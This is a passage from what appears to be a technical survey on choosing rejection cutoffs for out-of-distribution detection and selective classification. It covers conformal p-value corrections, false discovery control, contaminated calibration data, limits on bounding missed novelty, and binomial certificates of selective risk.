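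This search covers a single α chosen in advance. A designer may instead want to compare many cutoffs before choosing one, or to pass the p-values to a procedure that tests many inputs together. Both uses require a guarantee that holds at every level simultaneously. Bates and colleagues construct one from a list of numbers b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ, chosen so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the ith smallest of n uniform random numbers is at most bᵢ for every i simultaneously. They replace a p-value of i/(n + 1) with bᵢ. An input with that p-value scores below the ith lowest calibration score, so the true share of familiar inputs that score as low is at most bᵢ whenever the bounds hold.

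They compare four ways to choose the list. The values below are for 1,000 calibration examples and δ = 0.1.

| Correction | Shape of the adjustment | A p-value of 0.001 becomes | Exact guarantee for finite n |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKWM | adds nearly the same amount to every p-value | 0.040 | yes |
| Simes | tight for the smallest p-values, loose for large ones | 0.0046 | yes |
| Asymptotic | follows the sampling error at each rank | 0.0041 | no |
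| Monte Carlo | takes the smaller of Simes and a stricter asymptotic value, set by simulation | 0.0046 | yes |

Bates and colleagues print a value above 0.1 for DKWM, but their formula gives 0.040. DKWM is a poor choice here because abstention depends on small p-values, which it inflates most in relative terms. The Simes correction keeps them small, but it leaves a single test conservative even with unlimited calibration data. In the version that Bates and colleagues recommend, a nominal 5% test then behaves like a test at 3.75% or less. With the Monte Carlo correction, the effective level approaches the full 5% as the calibration set grows.

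Novello and colleagues applied the Monte Carlo correction to the false rejection rates used to compute published AUROC figures. With δ = 0.01, the correction lowered most AUROC scores on the OpenOOD benchmark by about one to two percentage points. When CIFAR-10 was compared with similar-looking novel images, the AUROC of maximum softmax probability fell from 87.7% to 86.6%. Methods on such benchmarks often differ by less than a point, so the correction can exceed the improvement claimed for a new method.

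### Testing a batch of inputs

In the earlier example with 100 novel inputs among 10,000, a 5% false rejection rate meant that 91% of the rejected inputs were familiar. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard method for testing many hypotheses together, controls this share directly. It works on a batch of m inputs:

1. Compute the p-values and sort them from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest j for which the jth p-value is at most αj/m.
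3. Reject the j inputs with the smallest p-values, or none if no such j exists.

Suppose a batch has ten inputs, α = 0.2, and the five smallest p-values are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.07 and 0.21. The first five limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, so the procedure rejects four inputs. The cutoff depends on the batch, so the designer can't fix it in advance, but the procedure still needs no novel examples or labels.

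The p-values in a batch are not independent, because they all use the same calibration set. If the calibration scores are high, fewer of them fall below any given test score, and every p-value in the batch tends to be smaller. Bates and colleagues show that the correlation between the p-values of two familiar inputs is 1/(n + 2). They also prove that the p-values have a form of positive dependence under which the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is known to keep the false discovery rate at or below α multiplied by the share of the batch that is familiar.

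Positive dependence is harmless here because the false discovery rate is the expected fraction of rejections that are false. When one familiar input gets a very small p-value, the others tend to have small p-values too, so the procedure tends to reject more inputs, and that false rejection makes up a smaller fraction of the total.

Randomized p-values keep this guarantee if each input gets its own independent random draw. Deng and Fu also examine a refinement that gives the smaller draws to the less familiar inputs, which can push the false discovery rate above α.

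The minimum p-value is more restrictive for a batch than for a single input. Suppose α is 0.1, the batch has 10,000 inputs and the calibration set has 999 examples. The smallest possible p-value is 0.001, and the limit αj/m doesn't reach 0.001 until j = 100, so the procedure must reject at least 100 inputs or none. If 100 inputs are novel, about 10 of the 9,900 familiar ones will score below every calibration example by chance, so the procedure will reject nothing unless about 90 of the novel ones also score that low. With 9,999 calibration examples, the procedure can reject as few as 10 inputs.

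The false discovery guarantee is also marginal. Bates and colleagues measured how much the false discovery rate varies between calibration sets on seven public data sets, using batches in which 10% of the inputs were novel. They set a target rate of 20% and used a version of the procedure that estimates the familiar share of the batch. The table below shows five of the data sets, with results for the Monte Carlo correction in the "adjusted" columns.

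| Data set | Novel inputs caught, ordinary p-values | Novel inputs caught, adjusted | 90th percentile of false discovery rate, ordinary | 90th percentile, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 98.1% | 98.0% | 22.8% | 19.8% |
| KDDCup99 | 75.4% | 68.4% | 23.0% | 16.8% |
| Credit card | 67.9% | 61.1% | 22.8% | 20.2% |
| Digits | 41.7% | 9.6% | 26.6% | 17.3% |
| Mammography | 17.6% | 5.9% | 28.6% | 17.0% |

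With the ordinary p-values, the average false discovery rate met the target or missed it by a fraction of a point, but one calibration set in ten had a rate at or above the figure in the fourth column. The correction brought these high rates down to about 20% or less. It lost almost no detections on the shuttle data, where novel inputs were easy to detect, but more than three quarters of them on the digits data.

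Even with a fixed calibration set, the false discovery rate is an average over batches. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) uses the joint distribution of the familiar inputs' p-values to derive simultaneous upper bounds on the false discovery proportion, the share of rejections in a given batch that are false.

Fisher's combination test asks whether a batch contains any novel inputs at all, and ordinary conformal p-values can invalidate it. The test adds up −2 ln p over the batch and raises an alarm if the sum is too large for m independent uniform p-values. Each pair of terms has a correlation of only 1/(n + 2), but the number of pairs grows with the square of m. The variance of the sum is larger than under independence by a factor of

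$$1 + \frac{m-1}{n+2} \approx 1 + \gamma$$

where γ is the number of test inputs per calibration example. For large n, Bates and colleagues show that a test at a nominal 5% has an actual false alarm rate of

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.645}{\sqrt{1+\gamma}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The rate is 12.2% with one test input per calibration example and 20.5% with three. It approaches 50% as γ increases. These are averages over calibration sets. With three test inputs per calibration example, one calibration set in ten has a false alarm rate of 71.7% or more.

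The tester can easily correct the average false alarm rate by dividing the sum's distance from 2m, its expected value under independence, by $\sqrt{1+\gamma}$ before comparing it with the usual limit. Using calibration-conditional p-values instead also covers the calibration set in hand, but reduces detection power somewhat.

### Novel inputs hidden in the calibration set

The guarantees above assume that every calibration example is familiar. As noted earlier, hidden novel examples usually make the system more lenient. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* gives a bound that shows when this happens. Suppose that the calibration set contains n₀ familiar and n₁ novel examples, and let A be the expected share of those novel examples that score at or above the cutoff. Then

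$$P(\text{false rejection}) \le \alpha - \frac{n_1}{n_0+1}\,(1-\alpha-A)$$

At α = 0.05, contamination makes the system more lenient as long as fewer than 95% of the hidden novel examples pass the cutoff. If 30 of the 1,000 calibration examples were novel and the bell curves were the same as before, the false rejection rate would fall to about 3.4%, and the share of novel examples the system misses would rise from 36% to 43%.

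The guarantee can fail if the hidden novel examples look more familiar than the familiar ones do, but the failure is small when contamination is light. Even if all 30 novel examples passed the cutoff, the bound would rise only to 5.15%.

Deleting the most suspicious calibration examples is risky because some of them are familiar inputs with low scores. Without them, calibration scores tend to be higher than those of new familiar inputs, so the cutoff is too high. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection* proposes that a person label the lowest-scoring examples and that only those confirmed as novel be removed. Its experiments used CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and six other image sets as novel data, with a false rejection target of 1%. The results are averages over the six sets, and the last column compares detection with detection using the untouched calibration set.

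| Treatment of the calibration set | False rejection, 1% contaminated | 3% contaminated | 5% contaminated | Relative detection, 5% contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left as it is | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.00 |
| Lowest scores deleted without checking | 1.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% | 4.16 |
| 50 lowest scores labeled, novel ones removed | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.79 |
| 50 random examples labeled, only familiar ones kept | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
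| All novel examples removed (ideal) | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.96 |

Unchecked deletion caught the most novel images only because it rejected more than three times as many familiar ones as the target allowed. Labeling the 50 examples with the lowest scores recovered most of the lost detection while keeping false rejections within the target. The proven bound for this method is slightly above α, and the proof assumes at most α(n + 1) labels, so using 50 labels at a 1% target requires at least 4,999 calibration examples. On the shuttle data, the method stayed within its target even with more labels than the proof covers.

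When the same 50 labels were used on random examples, the system could not reject anything, because a 1% target requires at least 99 clean calibration examples and the labels produced at most 50.

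## Why familiar data cannot bound missed novelty, and what stand-ins achieve

A method that uses only familiar data cannot limit missed novelty unless the designer assumes something about the novel inputs that will arrive. This is true of both the percentile rule and conformal calibration.

### The argument

Let A be the set of inputs that the system accepts, P the distribution of familiar inputs and Q the distribution of novel inputs. The argument has four premises:

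1. The missed-novelty rate is the share of Q that falls inside A.
2. The calibration set comes from P, so it can determine the cutoff, and therefore A, but it contains no draws from Q.
3. P does not determine Q. An archive of known skin lesions leaves open which other skin conditions patients will have.
4. A contains some inputs that could be novel.

Q could therefore lie entirely inside A, in which case the system would miss every novel input. No bound below 100% on the miss rate holds for every possible Q unless the system rejects everything.

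A system that accepts inputs at random faces the same problem. Let a(x) be the probability that it accepts input x, and suppose the designer wants missed novelty to be at most m for every novel distribution Q. Since Q could produce only copies of any given x, a(x) must be at most m for every x. The system therefore accepts at most a share m of familiar inputs too. Holding missed novelty to 5% means rejecting at least 95% of familiar inputs, and a system could do equally well by ignoring its inputs and accepting 5% of them at random. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove a similar general result, that no method can guarantee better performance than chance without assumptions about which novel distributions are relevant.

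More calibration data do not help. They make the false rejection rate more predictable, but a larger set still contains no draws from Q.

Suppose two cameras use the same classifier of cats, dogs and horses, with the same calibration set and cutoff. Scores for familiar inputs follow the earlier bell curve centered at 4, and the cutoff accepts 95% of them. The novel inputs are trucks, with scores centered at 0, and foxes, with scores centered at 3.

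| Camera | Trucks among novel inputs | Foxes among novel inputs | False rejection | Missed novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadside | 90% | 10% | 5% | 8% |
| Woodland | 10% | 90% | 5% | 67% |

The two camera owners have identical calibration data, so no calculation on those data could give both the right figure. Novel inputs can even score higher than familiar ones. If the novel inputs' scores were centered at 6, the system would accept more than 99.9% of them. Deep generative models are networks that estimate how probable an image is. Zhang and colleagues study a real case in which these models assign higher probabilities to novel images than to familiar ones.

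Even if the argument holds, a detector can work well on the novel inputs it meets, but familiar data cannot guarantee that it will. Replies to the argument therefore either restrict Q, which addresses the third premise, or try to keep novel inputs out of A, which addresses the fourth.

### Assuming that novelty is spread evenly

A long-standing assumption is that novel inputs are not concentrated anywhere. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, formalize this assumption with a reference distribution μ, such as the uniform distribution over all possible inputs. If h(x) is the density of familiar inputs relative to μ, the system accepts x when h(x) exceeds a level ρ. The accepted inputs form a density level set.

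If novel inputs follow μ, this rule is optimal. Suppose an input is familiar with probability s = 1/(1 + ρ) and otherwise comes from μ. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{familiar} \mid x) = \frac{s\,h(x)}{s\,h(x) + 1 - s}$$

This exceeds one half exactly when h(x) > (1 − s)/s = ρ, so the level set contains the inputs that are more likely familiar than novel. Among regions that accept the same share of familiar inputs, it also accepts the smallest share of μ.

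If the designer assumes that novel inputs follow a reference distribution μ, the missed-novelty rate is μ(A), the share of μ inside the accepted region A. The designer can estimate this rate by generating artificial inputs from μ. Novel inputs do not have to follow μ exactly. If no region is more than C times as probable under their actual distribution Q as under μ, the missed-novelty rate is at most C × μ(A). With μ(A) = 2% and C = 10, the bound is 20%.

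The weakness is the choice of μ. Suppose a system measures objects between 1 and 100 cm long and accepts those up to 10 cm. It misses 9% of novel objects if their lengths are spread evenly in centimeters, but 50% if they are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Familiar data cannot show which scale is right. Steinwart and colleagues acknowledge that μ and ρ together define what counts as an anomaly, and note that many popular density-based algorithms implicitly take μ to be uniform.

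When novelty is concentrated in one region, a more accurate model of familiar data can be a worse detector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives a one-dimensional example with familiar inputs centered at 0, novel inputs centered at 2, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. Scoring inputs by their true familiar density ranks them by distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A badly wrong model, centered far to the left, ranks inputs from left to right and has an AUROC of 92.1%. With novel inputs centered at −2 instead, the accurate model still scores 85.5%, but the wrong one falls to 7.9%. The accurate density is a sensible choice when novelty could lie on either side, though it is not the best choice for every distribution of novel inputs.

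### Restricting which novel distributions can occur

Learning theory offers a way to ask which restrictions on Q are enough. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend an earlier conference paper, *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, 2022). They consider a set of allowed situations D, each made up of a familiar distribution, a novel distribution and a share of novel inputs. An algorithm sees n familiar examples and outputs a classifier ĥₙ from a class H, whose classifiers can label an input as one of the known classes or as novel. Detection is learnable if, for some algorithm and some sequence ε(n) that shrinks to zero,

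$$\mathbb{E}\,[R_D(\hat h_n)] - \inf_{h \in H} R_D(h) \le \varepsilon(n) \quad \text{for every allowed } D$$

Here $R_D$ is the expected loss from mistakes on familiar and novel inputs together. The condition compares the algorithm only with the best classifier in H. If even that classifier misses many novel inputs, detection can be learnable and still work poorly.

In ordinary supervised learning, guarantees of this form can hold for every distribution, but Fang and colleagues prove that they cannot for novelty detection. If familiar and novel inputs may overlap, detection is not learnable with either risk or AUROC as the performance measure. Even without overlap, detection using classifiers built from fully connected neural networks is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

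Having a finite number of possible inputs can help. Suppose there are only 100, and no input can be both familiar and novel. A system memorizes 1,000 familiar examples and rejects any input it has not seen. It never accepts a novel input, and on average it rejects at most 3.7% of familiar ones, because few of them are still unseen. The number of possible small digital photographs is also finite, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible color images of 32 by 32 pixels. A system that memorized its examples would reject almost every new photograph, whether familiar or novel.

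Other restrictions are closer to practice. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable for images when novel images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. This condition fits the trucks in the camera example better than the foxes. They also conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) distinguish uniform from non-uniform learnability and show that several negative results become positive under the non-uniform definition. In learning theory generally, a uniform guarantee requires one sample size that is large enough for every allowed case, while a non-uniform guarantee lets the necessary size depend on the case. The non-uniform results advance the theory but are less useful for setting a cutoff, because a designer who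 doesn't know which case applies also doesn't know whether the sample is large enough.

### Why classifiers accept novel inputs

The fourth premise would fail if a confidence score kept all novel inputs out of the accepted region. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that a classifier's scores can't be expected to do this. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns features that separate the two. If an image of an airplane has features that the classifier associates with cats, the classifier can label it a cat with high confidence. The score measures how strongly the classifier favors one known class over the others, not whether the input belongs to any of them.

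In one test, researchers trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with those of the cats. A detector that measured the distance from each input's features to those of the known classes had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. Detectors can also flag familiar images as novel. Some ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the classifier has low confidence in any one label. The AUROC for separating these photographs from novel images was only about 60%.

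To estimate how much of the problem a better score could fix, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and novel images. Even this "oracle" could not fully separate the two groups. With the largest network they tested, its AUROC on the hardest novel set was more than five percentage points short of perfect. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is somewhat too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might separate the same features better.

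A further experiment shows that the missing information concerns Q. Selecting the feature directions that best separated ImageNet from one novel data set improved the distance-based detector by more than 10 percentage points on average. But with one of the networks, the directions chosen for one novel set made detection worse on the other two. Without novel examples, a designer would not know which directions to keep.

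### Misclassified familiar examples as stand-ins

A stand-in for novelty replaces the missing draws from Q with other data. If a future novel input were exchangeable with the stand-ins, the rank argument behind conformal calibration would also apply to missed novelty. With 99 stand-ins, accepting only inputs that score above the fifth-highest stand-in would limit average missed novelty to 5%. But real novel inputs may score higher than the stand-ins, and familiar data can't show whether they do.

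The cheapest stand-ins are familiar inputs that the model gets wrong. DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, choose the cutoff as follows:

1. Run the classifier on held-out familiar examples with known labels.
2. Divide them into correct and incorrect predictions.
3. For each possible cutoff, average the share of correct predictions rejected and the share of incorrect ones accepted.
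4. Use the cutoff with the lowest average to detect novel inputs.

They tested this with maximum softmax probability and with a score that the network learns. The learned score is an extra output c between 0 and 1. Training replaces the probability p of the correct class with cp + (1 − c) and adds to the loss a penalty of −λ log c, which grows as c falls. If p is 0.5 and c is 0.8, the adjusted probability is 0.6. A low c reduces the total loss only when the network's prediction is poor, so c can serve as a confidence score.

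The familiar data were CIFAR-10, and the novel data combined several sets of photographs. The table gives the detection error on novel images, the average of the false rejection and missed-novelty rates. "Mistakes" means the cutoff was set using misclassified familiar examples.

| Network | Softmax, cutoff from novel images | Softmax, cutoff from mistakes | Learned score, cutoff from novel images | Learned score, cutoff from mistakes |
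|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 11.6% | 11.8% | 10.9% | 12.7% |
| WideResNet | 12.4% | 12.5% | 9.7% | 10.6% |
| VGG13 | 11.7% | 12.3% | 9.1% | 10.8% |

Using mistakes on familiar data as stand-ins for novel inputs worsened results by at most 0.6 percentage points with softmax and by up to 1.8 with the learned score. On DenseNet, the drop made the learned score worse than softmax.

The cutoff from mistakes was higher than the best cutoff for novel images in every test, so DeVries and Taylor call the method conservative. It is conservative only when novel inputs score lower than the classifier's own mistakes. Suppose correct predictions follow the bell curve centered at 4 and mistakes follow one centered at 2. The method puts the cutoff halfway between them, at 3, and rejects 16% of correct predictions. If novel scores are centered at 0, the system misses only 0.1% of novel inputs. If they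 are centered at 3, like the foxes' scores, it misses half of them, and the best cutoff would have been 3.5.

Using misclassified familiar images as stand-ins also requires labels and enough mistakes. The three softmax classifiers had error rates of 3% to 5%, so 10,000 familiar images would supply only 300 to 500 stand-ins, and a more accurate model would produce fewer.

### Leaving known classes out

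Another stand-in is a known class that the model has not been trained on. Ejilemele and Mendez-Mendez (2023), in *Continual Improvement of Threshold-Based Novelty Detection*, use this idea for a system that meets new classes one at a time and learns each of them. Its original cutoff for each class was one standard deviation below the mean score of that class's training examples. They replace the one with a multiplier η, chosen in three steps:

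1. Leave out one known class and train a model on the others.
2. Find the value of η that best balances accuracy on the remaining classes against detection of the missing one.
3. Repeat for every known class and average the values of η.

Each experiment began with five of a data set's ten classes. The results below are averages over ten runs for the first novel class, before the system had learned any new classes. The "ideal" rule set η using data from the novel class.

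| Familiar data | Rule | η | Familiar inputs accepted and labeled correctly | Missed novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Original | 1 | 84.9% | 3.2% |
| | Classes left out | 1.56 | 92.8% | 9.2% |
| | Ideal | 1.55 | 92.0% | 6.4% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Original | 1 | 79.5% | 33.3% |
| | Classes left out | 0.72 | 72.4% | 27.8% |
| | Ideal | 0.82 | 73.7% | 22.6% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Original | 1 | 55.0% | 45.1% |
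| | Classes left out | 0.17 | 30.2% | 13.9% |
| | Ideal | 0.62 | 47.2% | 37.8% |

On handwritten digits, leaving out known classes gave almost exactly the ideal η. On photographs, it gave a much stricter cutoff, and the system accepted and correctly labeled only 30% of familiar images. This may be partly because the method measures familiar scores on training examples instead of on a separate calibration set.

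Ejilemele and Mendez-Mendez report consistent improvements over the original rule in the average of familiar accuracy and novelty detection. But at this first stage, the average rose only 0.4 percentage points on digits and fell from 72.6% to 72.3% on clothing. The gains were larger in later stages, after the method had updated η using novel classes it had already encountered. The later CIFAR-10 results are also weak evidence about cutoffs, because the underlying classifier had largely stopped working. With six known classes, the original rule accepted and correctly labeled only 18% of familiar images and detected no novel ones.

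Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, leave out random groups of classes instead of single ones. Their method adjusts the internal settings of a detector, such as the level at which it clips large activations in the network. It does not choose the cutoff, which still has to come from a rule such as the percentile rule. The procedure has five steps:

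1. Choose a random group of classes and train a network on the rest.
2. Repeat with different groups and group sizes. For CIFAR-10, this meant ten groups of each size from one to five, or 50 networks.
3. For each group size, find the detector settings with the highest average AUROC for separating the included classes from the missing ones.
4. Draw fresh samples to compare the group sizes, and keep the settings for the best one.
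5. Apply those settings to the original network, trained on all classes.

Mondal and colleagues compared the method with two other stand-ins, random noise and familiar images with small adversarial changes. The table shows AUROC for CIFAR-100, averaged over six novel data sets. KNN measures the distance from an input's features to those of nearby training examples, and the other detectors alter the network's activations before computing a score.

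| Detector | Settings to tune | Noise | Adversarial images | Classes left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 1 | 81.5% | 81.5% | 81.6% |
| ReAct | 1 | 76.8% | 79.2% | 80.7% |
| ASH | 1 | 79.1% | 79.2% | 79.0% |
| VRA | 3 | 68.7% | 79.1% | 80.8% |
| PLF | 7 | 67.6% | 80.1% | 80.9% |

The choice of stand-in mattered most for the detectors with several settings. VRA and PLF scored more than 10 percentage points lower when tuned on noise than when tuned by leaving out classes or on adversarial images. The advantage of leaving out classes over adversarial images was much smaller. KNN was hardly affected by the choice and had the highest average here, so a detector with little to tune can be an alternative to a good stand-in. But on ImageNet, KNN did worse than PLF when Mondal and colleagues tuned both by leaving out classes.

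DeVries and Taylor's results suggest why noise is a poor stand-in. With a house-number classifier and a cutoff that accepted 95% of familiar images, their learned score missed 0.1% of uniform noise but 14.0% of one set of cropped scene photographs. A designer who tested only on noise would have expected almost perfect detection.

Mondal and colleagues also compared their method with tuning on real novel images from the OpenOOD benchmark, and they describe the results as generally comparable. On the two ImageNet data sets, however, leaving out classes did better in eight of ten comparisons for novel images that resembled the familiar ones, though often by less than one percentage point. It did worse in all ten comparisons for very different images, by up to 3.4 points. This is probably because the left-out classes come from the same data set as the familiar ones, so they are better stand-ins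 for similar novelty than for distant novelty.

Both methods require retraining, which Mondal and colleagues say is manageable for image classifiers of the size they tested but could be expensive for large language models.

### Known threats, generic threats and familiar data alone

A designer could also collect many kinds of unusual input and hope that the real ones will be similar. Dang and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 24 monitors, made by combining three familiar data sets, two networks and four confidence scores. Each monitor faced nine threats: three sets of novel classes, three kinds of image distortion and three adversarial attacks. For each threat, the researchers chose the cutoff using four different sets of data:

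- Familiar data only
- Familiar data and the threat that the monitor would face
- Familiar data and the other eight threats
- Familiar data and all nine threats

They then tested each cutoff on separate examples of familiar data and the target threat. The monitors were meant to reject wrong answers, whatever the input. The researchers chose some cutoffs to maximize the geometric mean, √(recall × specificity), where recall is the share of wrong answers rejected and specificity is the share of right answers accepted. They chose others to maximize F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of rejected answers that were wrong. In 116 of 864 experiments, maximizing F1 without adjustment produced a cutoff that rejected every test input, so they rebalanced the numbers of right and wrong answers before using F1.

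Results were best when the threat was known. Adding examples of that threat to the other eight threats made no significant difference, apparently because they were too small a part of the mixture. When the threat was unknown, familiar data alone with the geometric mean did better than familiar data plus generic threats with rebalanced F1 when success was measured by the geometric mean, but there was no significant difference when it was measured by F1. Dang and colleagues therefore recommend using familiar data alone when the threat is unknown.

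They illustrate the effect with a CIFAR-10 classifier and an adversarial attack. Each cutoff below maximizes the geometric mean on its own tuning set.

| Data used to choose the cutoff | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers accepted | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar only | 90.9% | 68.1% | 78.7% |
| Familiar and this attack | 87.9% | 71.3% | 79.1% |
| Familiar and the other threats | 61.3% | 84.3% | 71.9% |

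The other threats included unusual images that the classifier still labeled correctly. The procedure lowered the cutoff to avoid rejecting too many of these images, and the monitor then accepted far more wrong answers caused by the attack. Dang and colleagues chose this example partly because the tuning sets differed greatly, so it shows how the problem arises but not how large it typically is.

The researchers used only familiar data, but they still needed a stand-in to compute recall, so they used familiar examples that the classifier had labeled incorrectly. Their method is close to that of DeVries and Taylor, who in effect maximize the ordinary average of recall and specificity instead of the geometric mean. Dang and colleagues tested the idea on many more combinations, although their goal was to catch errors. For novel classes, catching errors is largely the same as catching novelty.

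They also compared the geometric mean with a version of the 95% rule that accepts 95% of correct predictions. The geometric mean gave better F1 and geometric-mean scores, while the 95% rule had higher precision and specificity. These results partly follow from how the methods are defined, since the 95% rule fixes the share of correct predictions accepted and doesn't balance it against recall. Seeking that balance can also mean rejecting many correct predictions. In the example above, the cutoff chosen from familiar data rejected 32% of them in the test.

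Generic stand-ins have similar limits when designers use them to train the classifier itself. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* examined outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to assign low confidence to a collection of outside images. It improved detection on most novel data sets but not on handwritten digits, which looked very different from the outside images. It also reduced accuracy on shifted versions of familiar images by more than 10%. In another test, the researchers trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an "unknown" class. It recognized bottles and cans as unknown, but it did not reliably recognize hamsters and mice, which were more like the keyboards and porcupines than the cups and skyscrapers.

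## Cutoffs that limit errors among the answers given

A calibration set of familiar inputs usually includes some that the model gets wrong. If the designer has the correct label for each example, they can measure how often the model errs at each level of confidence. They can then set a cutoff meant to reject wrong answers and put an upper limit on selective risk, the error rate among the answers given. This limit holds as long as the deployed system receives only familiar inputs.

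### Chow's rule

The classic rule derives the cutoff from costs. Suppose a wrong answer costs $C_e$, an abstention costs $C_a$ and a right answer costs nothing. If the model's answer to an input is right with probability p, answering costs $(1-p)\,C_e$ on average. The system should answer when this is no more than $C_a$, which means

$$p \ge 1 - \frac{C_a}{C_e}$$

If an error costs $100 and having a person review the input costs $5, the cutoff is 0.95. Below that confidence, the expected cost of answering is more than the $5 for review. No other rule has a lower expected cost, because this one takes the cheaper option for every input. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) presented it as the optimum rejection rule for pattern recognition.

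The p in this derivation is the true probability of being right, which a model's score may not match. Suppose a classifier reports 0.96 for a group of inputs but gets only 80% of them right. The rule accepts them at an apparent cost of $4 each, but the real cost is $20, four times the price of a review. With true probabilities, a designer could find the error rate without labels by averaging 1 − p over the accepted inputs. Chow notes that the error rate follows directly from the reject function, which describes how often the system abstains at each cutoff.

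*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on which side of the cutoff p falls. With a cutoff of 0.8, the decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. A score that overstates p in the same way for every input can therefore still give optimal decisions if the designer raises the cutoff to compensate.

A single cutoff is not enough when the distortion in scores differs between classes. Suppose that among answers with a score of 0.9, "cat" is right 97% of the time and "dog" 85%. If the required accuracy is 95%, the system should answer "cat" and abstain on "dog" at that score. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain estimation errors, and proposes a separate cutoff for each class. *Optimal strategies for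 reject option classifiers* describes the common practice of using estimated probabilities in the rule anyway.

A designer who doesn't trust the probabilities, or can't quantify the harm of an error, can instead set a maximum selective risk (the error rate among the answers given) and check candidate cutoffs against labeled answers.

### How many answers a certificate needs

Suppose a designer fixes a cutoff before looking at any labels. The cutoff accepts 500 calibration examples, and the model gets 10 of them wrong. The observed error rate is 2%, but the true rate could be higher.

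If the examples are independent draws, the number of errors among n accepted answers has a binomial distribution. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound is the error rate u at which k or fewer errors would occur with probability exactly δ:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} u^i (1-u)^{n-i} = \delta$$

For k = 10, n = 500 and δ = 0.05, the solution is about 3.4%. At that error rate, 500 answers would contain about 17 errors on average, and 10 or fewer only one time in 20. The designer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the selective risk is at most 3.4%, and this guarantee is calibration-conditional.

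With no errors, the equation reduces to $(1-u)^n = \delta$. Certifying a 1% error rate at 95% confidence requires $0.99^n \le 0.05$, so n must be at least 299. One error raises the requirement to 473 accepted answers, and two errors raise it to 628. Rejected examples don't count toward these totals, so a system that answers half of its inputs needs about twice as many labeled examples.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound:

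$$\frac{k}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Hoeffding's bound is much looser than the exact binomial bound when errors are rare, because it allows for as much random variation as an error rate of 50% would produce. At 95% confidence, 10 errors in 500 answers give an upper limit of 7.5% on the error rate, and showing that the rate is at most 1% would take 14,979 answers without an error.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, compared the Hoeffding and Clopper-Pearson bounds on language models. They split each question set in half at random 100 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answering multiple-choice questions with a 5% error target, Hoeffding's bound certified no cutoff in 89 of the splits. The Clopper-Pearson bound certified a cutoff in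 all 100, and the system answered 57% of the test questions.

### Choosing among many cutoffs

Designers usually compute the error rate at many cutoffs and take the lowest cutoff that looks safe. Using the same data to choose the cutoff and estimate its error rate makes the estimate too optimistic. Suppose ten cutoffs all have a true error rate of 3%, and the designer estimates each rate from a separate set of 500 accepted answers. The estimates vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points, and the lowest of the ten estimates averages a little under 2%. In practice, different cutoffs accept mostly the same answers, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

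Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, construct an exact example with 25 calibration answers and a target error rate of 20%. The rule uses the lowest cutoff at which the number of errors plus one is at most 20% of the number of accepted answers. Even with the extra error added as a safety allowance, 20.8% of the answers given are wrong, averaged over calibration sets.

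The simplest correction is to divide δ equally among the candidate cutoffs. If the designer lists K cutoffs in advance and tests each one at δ/K, the chance that any of the K bounds is too low is at most δ. The drawback is that each bound becomes looser as K grows.

Geifman and El-Yaniv reduce the number of tests with a binary search:

1. Sort the m labeled examples by confidence score.
2. Place the cutoff at the middle example, then count the accepted answers and the errors among them.
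3. Compute a binomial upper bound at $\delta/\lceil \log_2 m \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. If the bound is below the target, move to a lower cutoff, halfway through the remaining range. Otherwise move to a higher one.
5. Repeat until the search has made $\lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ tests.

With 5,000 examples, the search takes 13 tests. On ImageNet, Geifman and El-Yaniv report a certified error rate of 2%, with 99.9% confidence, for a model that answers almost 60% of the test images. They counted an answer as right if the correct class was among the model's five highest-ranked guesses.

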